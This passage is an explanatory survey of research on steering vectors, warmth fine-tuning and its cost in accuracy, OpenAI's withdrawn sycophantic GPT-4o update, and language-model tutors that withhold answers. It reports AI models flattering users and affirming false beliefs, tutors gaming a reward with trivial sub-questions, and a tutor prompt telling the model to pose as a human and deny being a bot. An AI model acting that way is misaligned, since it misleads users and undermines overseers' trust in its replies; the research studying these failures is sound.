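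If h · w + b is 0.9 at one token, the program adds 0.9αz. If it is −0.4 at the next token, the program adds nothing. Steering with a mean-difference vector would have added the same amount at both tokens.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three personality traits: being evil, flattering the user and making things up. They adjusted each vector's strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then had a language model score how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

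| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, one layer, equal strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, all layers, equal strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation, all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

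Imitation therefore closes the gap for broad traits. Much of the gain comes from steering at every layer. When the program does that, varying the strength from token to token makes little difference, perhaps because later layers can redistribute steering applied at the wrong token.

The vectors' advantage over prompts is small in the two Llama models. It also depends on the prompts used for comparison, which were ready-made instructions. The vectors were derived only from replies in which those instructions had worked. A more carefully written prompt might also outperform the ready-made ones.

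AxBench, an earlier benchmark, tests a much wider range of targets, with 500 concepts for each of two Gemma 2 models. Its score is also a harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 2. Mean-difference vectors had scored only 0.178 on the smaller model and 0.322 on the larger, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompts. Imitation at all layers with varying strength beat prompts on both models, scoring 0.871 and 1.120. The best one-layer versions scored lower than prompts, at 0.618 and 0.903. In the smaller model, the all-layer version expressed the concepts more strongly but answered the questions less well. The training replies for AxBench also came from a stronger model, which may have given the vectors an advantage over prompting the small model directly.

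Exact instructions remain difficult for steering vectors. When asked to follow a format, such as dividing a reply into sections, Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of instructions with the all-layer version with varying strength and 85.7% with a prompt. The vectors beat the prompt in one of the four models tested. The comparison was partly unfair, because 5 of the 12 kinds of instruction contained a detail such as the number of sections, and one vector can't encode every possible number. Without those five, the vectors beat prompts in three of the four models.

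Nobody in these tests trained an imitating vector for empathy or had people judge whether its replies were comforting. The method also needs a working prompt to learn from, so a developer who only wants the behaviour could use that prompt instead. The vector may be more useful when combined with the prompt. On the format instructions, adding a one-layer imitating vector to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma 2 9B and from 61.8% to 85.5% in Mistral 7B. Gemma's coherence hardly changed, but Mistral's fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

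## Training a model to be warm, and the cost in accuracy

A developer can remove a steering vector at any time, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer also makes it less accurate. They fine-tuned five models on ordinary replies rewritten to be friendlier, then asked the original and warm models the same questions.

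The University of Oxford's press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the original and warm models' answers to one question, whether Adolf Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that Hitler had killed himself in his bunker. The warm model called the subject an "intriguing piece of history" and wrote that many people believe he escaped. It also said that declassified US documents supported this idea.

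### How the researchers defined and measured warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer that it has good intentions, and so to see it as friendly, trustworthy and sociable. This is broader than empathy as EPITOME scores it, because a reply can sound friendly without showing any understanding of the user's situation.

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, code and advice, so that the models would not learn to be warm only in personal conversations. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of the same study, includes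 the instructions. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, informal language and the word "we", and to keep every fact unchanged. They also asked it to validate the user's feelings, which is close to agreeing with the user, though the instructions did not mention beliefs.

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. To track their warmth during training, the researchers used a metric called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2 to compare how likely a reply y would be from a friend and from a stranger:

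warmth(y) = log p(y | "My friend said") − log p(y | "The stranger said")

If GPT-2 assigns the reply twice as high a probability coming from a friend as from the other speaker, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The full metric also uses other pairs of speakers, such as a mentor and an examiner. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

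The metric is a poor measure of empathy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, found that it matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the replies, and the raters found the fine-tuned models warmer than the originals.

### Errors and agreement with false beliefs

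The test questions covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked against a key. In a sample, its marks matched those of two human graders 90% and 86% of the time.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for the model and the test, the average increase was 7.43 points.

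The researchers then added a personal remark to each question, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The table shows the gap between the warm and original models.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much the answer mattered | 7.42 |
| A remark about their relationship with the model | 6.55 |
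| Admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Affirming what users believe whether or not it is correct is called sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the warm models as about 40% more likely than the originals to do this. But not all of the 11 extra points come from sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues put the gap across all contexts at 7.60 points without a false belief and 10.98 with one:

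additional effect of the false belief = 10.98 − 7.60 = 3.38 points

Most of the damage was therefore a general loss of accuracy. For instance, when a GPT-4o trained to be warm was asked for the deadliest war that the United States did not take part in, it named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues put the increase in errors at 10 to 30 percentage points but don't explain how they got that range. The preprint gives each model's loss of accuracy in 18 conditions (nine contexts, each with and without a false belief).

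| Model | Loss on plain questions | Loss with sadness and a false belief | Conditions with a loss of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 15.1 | 2 of 18 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 10.2 | 2 of 18 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.9 | 0 of 18 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.9 | 16 of 18 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 27.5 | 12 of 18 |

Only about a third of the 90 results reach 10 points, and most of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen. The two Llama models lost 10 points or more only when the user was sad. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.43 points is a better estimate for an ordinary question.

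Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) use the phrase "up to 30% less accurate" in their announcement, which does not distinguish percentage points from relative change. Qwen's accuracy in its worst condition fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 points, or 36% in relative terms. GPT-4o lost only 4.1 points on plain questions, but its error rate rose by half, from 8.2% to 12.2%.

### What the four controls rule out

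Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it learns, so the researchers also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and mathematics with GSM8K. Four of the models did about as well as before. Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU, so general damage may explain some of its errors. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The larger models therefore probably did not suffer a broad loss of ability or safety training, but these results do not explain why a model that still does well on MMLU makes more mistakes on TriviaQA. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompted personas. The more sycophantic ones were less accurate under pressure from the user but had about the same general knowledge.

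Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. The 143-character difference would therefore account for only about half a point. With length included in the regression, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

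In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be cold, using the same conversations rewritten in a direct, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 percentage points lower than those of the original models, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. In these three models, then, neither the conversations themselves nor fine-tuning on them was enough to cause the warm models' loss of accuracy.

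But the researchers did not train any model on the original, unrewritten replies. Cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, so some of the gap between warm and cold models may come from benefits of the cold style. The scoring may also have widened the gap for the Llama models. It left out refusals on most tests, and the original Llama 70B declined 633 medical questions, the cold version 710 and the warm version 50. If the declined questions were harder than average, leaving them out made the warm version look worse by comparison. GPT-4o and Qwen seldom refused medical questions, so this can't explain their results.

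Prompting a model to be warm, without training it, also reduced accuracy, but less consistently. When the question contained a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. On plain questions, however, the warm prompt raised Llama's accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across the four tests.

The controls do not explain why training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. Another possibility is that the people who rate replies during training prefer warmth to correctness.

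### A challenge to the result, and attempts to avoid the cost

Shi and colleagues added the missing control. They assembled 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many as the Oxford team used, and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the change from the untrained model, in percentage points for the first three tests. CounselBench tests counselling replies, which a model judge scores for empathy.

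| Test | Llama: original / warm | Qwen3: original / warm | DeepSeek-R1: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| CounselBench score | −0.22 / +0.81 | −0.91 / +0.05 | −0.36 / +0.94 |

Accuracy across the nine factual results fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ too much from the test tasks. Their evidence is strong for these models, but it does not overturn the Oxford result, in which larger models lost accuracy after warm training and not after cold training on the same conversations. Training those larger models on unrewritten replies would be the best way to settle the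 question, but neither team did this.

The new experiments also provide little evidence about sycophancy. On the test that Shi and colleagues used, Llama gave a non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time before warm training, so the training could hardly make it worse.

They then tried to make the model warmer without making it less accurate. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as the tests, and varied the tone: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where the user might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. They also made a version that was warm throughout. Llama trained on the warm version kept its scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, but its CounselBench score rose by only 0.14, compared with 0.81 in the earlier experiment, and its score on an honesty test fell by 23 points. With the varied tone, the honesty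 score fell by 8 points and non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model still agreed with users more than 90% of the time.

Using a prompt to vary the tone worked better for GPT-4o mini. A prompt to be always warm lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested. In Llama, the prompt to be always warm raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved the medical reasoning score. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long prompt may have helped Llama reason step by step.

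*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a persona that does not readily go along with the user to train models for empathy. It suggests that the directions for warmth and for complying with harmful requests may partly coincide in a model's activations, so that training for one also increases the other. Even with this method, MMLU scores fell modestly in every model.

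### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which it later said had 500 million users a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was meant to improve the model's default personality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version instead flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

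The company trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and gave it fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Let the total reward be

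R = (1 − w) · main signal + w · user feedback

Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of w = 0.2 and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. With w = 0.3, the flattering one scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. A small change in the weight can therefore reverse which reply training favours, even though both signals are reasonable.

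The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, including tests of behaviour, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' approval, a decision it has since called wrong. The user trial was very unlikely to catch sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

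The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce the known limitations of even minor updates. The company's account of these plans contains no later evidence of how well they worked.

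### How users who want agreement affect everyone

Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it could not say how much each contributed. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) isolated one possible cause, the presence of users who reward agreement. They trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reaction was the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%.

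They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were at fault. They counted a model as endorsing a poster if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. The untrained model endorsed 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, and each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

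To find out whether the models had stopped recognising fault or had merely become more lenient, Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory. If H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses and F the share of at-fault ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A high d′ means that the model separates the two groups well, and a low c means that it endorses people readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% and 34%, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. According to one of the two model judges, raising the share of validation-seekers to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes imply that the model would endorse about 79% of blameless posters and 49% of at-fault ones. It could still tell them apart but had become more lenient with both.

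Asking for honesty barely reduced the increase in flattery. The model's endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request. Training had not specified what each user wanted, so the model became more agreeable to everyone. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly limited its flattery to users who wanted it.

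Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change. This resembles what happened at OpenAI, but an experiment with one small model and simulated users can't establish how the thumbs-up data affected GPT-4o.

### The tone settings in ChatGPT

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. ChatGPT now has seven base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI added separate settings for warmth and enthusiasm on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Users can set each to More, Default or Less, as they can for emoji and for headers and lists.

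OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the warmth setting with a request for interview tips. The warmer reply begins "You've got this" and recommends preparing a few strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The cooler reply recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and confirming the logistics. Less warmth is supposed to change only the tone, but in this example the cooler reply also contains more advice.

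OpenAI states that choosing a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues casts doubt on the assumption that a model's style is separate from its other properties, and cites an OpenAI help page on the same feature as an example of that assumption. They did not test ChatGPT's settings, and their results with warm prompts were mixed, so it is unknown how choosing More warmth affects accuracy.

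Making a model less warm may not fully fix sycophancy either. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, has 390 scenarios designed to elicit flattery and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. A prompt to be factual reduced sycophancy in every model tested, but the models more often withheld validation that the user deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. Without that prompt, Grok 4.6 was the least sycophantic model and also the coldest, failing 26.4% of the scenarios that called for validation.

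### Whether a set tone lasts

OpenAI says ChatGPT "will try to follow" a chosen characteristic, and that saved memories or instructions given in a chat can alter or override a base style. A tone may also fade when nobody asks for a change. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspected that models pay less attention to the opening instructions as more text accumulates. For example, a 100-token instruction followed by 20 messages of 300 tokens each makes up less than 2% of the text, although models don't divide their attention evenly. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the 2024 result came from Llama 2 70B talking to itself, so it may not apply to current models or to conversations with people.

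Newer evidence suggests that the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a direction in models' activations to track how far they moved from their usual assistant persona. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The experiment measured only the default persona, but it suggests that a tone chosen by the user may be least stable in emotional conversations, where warmth has the most influence on the user.

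Sycophancy can also grow as a conversation continues. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply. A test of single replies, like those in the Oxford study, would have missed these failures.

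## Language models as tutors that explain without giving the answer

In tutoring, too, the reply that pleases a user may not help them. A model trained to be helpful tends to give students the answer when they ask for it, and they can then finish the exercise without learning how to do the next one. A model acting as a tutor should instead give a partial explanation that leaves the student a step to work out.

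How much to leave out depends on what the student already understands. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a session in which Gemini 3.5 Flash helped a participant write an equation for a rectangular dog yard with sides x and y, 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but the participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The model asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant got that right. When it asked about the gate, they removed a whole side again. They understood perimeters but thought the gate replaced a side, so a general explanation of perimeters would not have helped. The model asked whether the gate took up the entire side, and the participant corrected the equation.

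Education researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice between giving help and withholding it. A tutor has to wait long enough for the student to benefit from struggling, but not so long that the student stays stuck. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) replayed 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck. A tutor with only a baseline prompt gave the answer in 50.7% of its replies.

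A tutor can also give too much away without stating the answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts it as leakage if the tutor does the decisive calculation or narrows the problem so far that the student no longer works out the key step. In the dog-yard problem, asking "What do you get if you subtract 10 from 2x + 2y?" would leak the answer.

### Rule-based tutors and stored hints

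Before language models, tutoring programs usually decided what to say (policy) separately from how to word it (realisation). One part of the program estimated what the student knew, and another selected a problem, hint or feedback. People wrote the hints in advance, often as a sequence that began with a general prompt and ended by revealing the step. This let teachers check every hint, but developers had to anticipate the mistakes students would make. A language model can respond to a mistake nobody foresaw, but it chooses and words the hint together, which makes it harder to notice when a supportive reply has done the reasoning for the student.

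*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors, using 274 participants in four areas of mathematics. Participants gained 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help. ChatGPT's hints produced larger gains than the tutors' hints in all four areas, but the differences were not statistically significant. The study suggests that a model can write hints about as good as those written by tutors, which would save tutors much of the work.

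### The experiment in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured how well students did with a chatbot's help and then without it. According to the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

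The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice:

- The control group had only the textbook and their notes.
- The second group also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. Its prompt contained the problem and asked the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully.
- The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model. Its prompt asked for small hints first and ruled out giving the full solution. It also contained the teachers' solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

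In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers' notes gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps leading to it. If a student had not started, the model was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student said the slope was 2, the model was to warn them that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope directly.

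Scores in the table are out of 100. The score in each chatbot row is the control group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. Based on the standard error, its effect on the exam was probably between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 2. The guardrails prevented the harm, but the students learned no more than they would have from a textbook. The GPT Tutor group nonetheless thought they had done significantly better on the exam, and the GPT Base group did not notice that they had done worse.

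### What the prompt and the teachers' notes contributed

GPT Tutor had both the hint rules and the teachers' notes, and no group had just one of them. The plain chatbot's mistakes help to separate their effects. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, made logical errors 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. They then estimated how its benefit during practice, in points out of 100, varied with its error rates:

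benefit = 36.2 − 44.8 × logical error rate − 49.2 × arithmetic error rate

With the average error rates, this gives 36.2 − 44.8 × 0.42 − 49.2 × 0.08 = 13.4 points, close to the 13.7 in the main results. On a problem that GPT Base never got wrong, its benefit would be 36.2 points, slightly more than the 33.7 estimated for GPT Tutor. Much of GPT Tutor's advantage during practice therefore probably came from the teachers' correct solutions.

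The exam results suggest that the hint rules explain much of the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. GPT Base's logical errors on a practice problem had no significant effect on scores for the matching exam problem, so wrong answers do not seem to have caused most of the harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying, noting that arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students should have found them easier to spot. Students most often asked GPT Base for just the answer, whereas GPT Tutor's users learned to ask for help and try their own solutions. But the model also had teachers' notes on which hints to give, and the rules might have worked less well without those notes.

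The best models of 2026 would get far more of these problems right. If the estimates hold, the higher accuracy would raise practice scores with a plain chatbot but would not stop students from copying.

An ordinary chatbot does not always reduce learning, though. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o. On tests without AI, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Its members most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. The gains faded for those who had AI write for them, but this comparison was not randomized because students chose how to use AI. The two experiments differ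 in subject, age group and task, but in both, students who had AI do the work got little lasting benefit.

### When a student stays stuck

A rule against giving the answer doesn't specify what the model should do when its hints fail. In the replay by Ahtisham and colleagues, a tutor whose prompt only forbade direct answers asked a follow-up question every time. A more detailed prompt, with scripted questions, their correct answers and instructions for different situations, produced more varied responses.

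That detailed prompt came from a GPT-4o tutor already used in a university chemistry course. In 1,260 sessions with it, questions helped most when a student first got stuck, and they helped less with each further turn. When a scripted question failed, students recovered on the next turn in 28.1% of cases if the tutor repeated the question and in 39.8% if it addressed their error instead. Each extra turn spent stuck lowered the odds of recovery by 12.7%. At that rate, a student with an even chance of recovering now would have about a 40% chance three turns later.

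These are correlations, and the students who stayed stuck may have found the problem harder. Still, they support a policy that counts failed attempts and moves from questions to feedback on the specific error, then to a worked step. The model had been prompted to give "increasingly specific, targeted hints", but nothing outside the model enforced this, whereas older tutoring programs have hint sequences designed to become more specific.

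### Training a tutor with simulated students

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a model to hold back answers by reinforcement learning. The tutor was Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama 3.1 8B played the student. Training used 10,000 mathematics problems and repeated these steps:

1. The tutor and student hold eight separate conversations about a problem, each up to 16 turns long.
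2. After each conversation, the student model answers the problem several times. The share of correct answers is r_sol.
3. A model judge checks whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether it was helpful, with two checks of each kind. The score r_ped is 1 if the conversation passes every check and 0 otherwise.
4. The program calculates a reward for each conversation and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

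The reward is

r = r_sol + λ · (r_ped − 1)

so a conversation that fails any check loses λ. Suppose the student gets 90% of its answers right after the tutor reveals the solution, and 50% right after a good hint. If λ is 0, revealing the solution earns more, 0.9 against 0.5. If λ is 0.5, it earns only 0.4, and training favours the hint.

The table shows the results on 500 new problems. The second column shows how much the student model's success rate rose after the conversation. A model from a different family judged whether the tutor leaked the answer.

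| Tutor | Rise in success (points) | Answer leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations the judges accepted | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

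Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.75 removed most of the leaks and kept more than two thirds of the student's improvement. Leaks did not fall steadily as λ rose, however, and the model trained with λ = 1 leaked more (18.4%) than the one trained with 0.75. When the penalty was low, the tutor took shortcuts such as breaking the solution into trivial questions like "2+3=?". Fine-tuning on accepted conversations did not reduce leaks.

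Reinforcement learning also reduced the tutor's own mathematical ability less than fine-tuning did. On the MATH500 test, fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score from 75.4% to 66.0%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning with a stricter penalty scored 73.6%. On a separate tutoring benchmark, however, the λ = 0.75 version's problem-solving accuracy fell from 87% to 79%.

The larger uncertainty is whether the trained tutor would teach anyone. The student model answers the same problem with the conversation still in its input, which resembles the practice period in the Turkish experiment more than the exam, and in that experiment GPT Base raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning requires a delayed test on new problems, and that they had not tried the tutor with real students. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026),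 a review of research up to August 2026, also concludes that fluent dialogue and high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that students learn.

### LearnLM in British classrooms

LearnLM, which leaked least in that test, is a family of Google models fine-tuned to teach in conversation and to follow a teacher's instructions. It barely helped the simulated student but did much better with real ones. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. The students used Eedi, a mathematics platform whose multiple-choice questions have wrong options that each correspond to a known misconception.

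After getting the first question of a unit wrong, 91 students received a prewritten hint for the option they chose, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace before the student saw them. As in the Turkish experiment, the model received material on each problem, including the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. It was prompted to ask short questions, one at a time, and not to give the answer.

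The table shows success rates adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Measure | Stored hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the best test of learning because students answered a question on a new topic without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the 95% range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the lead could be chance. It led stored hints by about 10 points, and that lead is much more certain. The comparison with hints is more open to bias, though, because students who cancelled a chat were counted as having received a hint. If impatient students cancelled more often, the hints would look worse than they were.

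Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and changed only one or two characters, usually emoji, in another 2%. A later review found five factual errors and no harmful content. But if each draft had the same independent chance of approval, tutors would have approved every draft unchanged in only about 23% of conversations with five drafts. The trial therefore provides good evidence for using LearnLM to assist a tutor, but weaker evidence for using it alone.

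Pacing accounted for 44.3% of the edits. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had found the answer or lost patience, so tutors explained the point or let the student go. In one case, a student had chosen the right option and LearnLM asked them to explain why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with the explanation. Another 33.6% of edits improved accuracy or clarity, and 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor said LearnLM's emoji came across as "a bit fake".

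The prompt also instructed LearnLM to pose as a named tutor and not to reveal that it was a bot. It included a sample reply telling rude students that they were speaking to a real person. When they agreed to take part, students learned that their tutors might use AI, and a human approved each message. The same prompt would be deceptive if no human supervised the tutor.

Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Their teachers were asked to use the feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and it raised mathematics results by 0.258 standard deviations. This is stronger evidence of lasting benefit than the Eedi trial, which measured how students did on the next question rather than over weeks of teaching.

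### Questions against stored explanations

LearnLM's advantage over stored hints could have come from the back-and-forth of the chat or from advice tailored to the student. Asher and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 400 adults who could not set up a basic equation for a fence. Participants worked on three problems like the one about the dog yard. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw an explanation written in advance, and a third saw that explanation plus one that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote about their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which asked guiding questions and gave the answer only if they were still stuck after six replies.

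The chats led to a correct equation after 64% of mistakes. On harder versions of the practised problems, people who had chatted scored 9 percentage points higher than those who had read explanations, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.048). The chats gave no advantage on the other test questions, and they took 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the explanations. People found the chats less frustrating than the explanations. They also rated the chats as less draining and less effortful, although Asher and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

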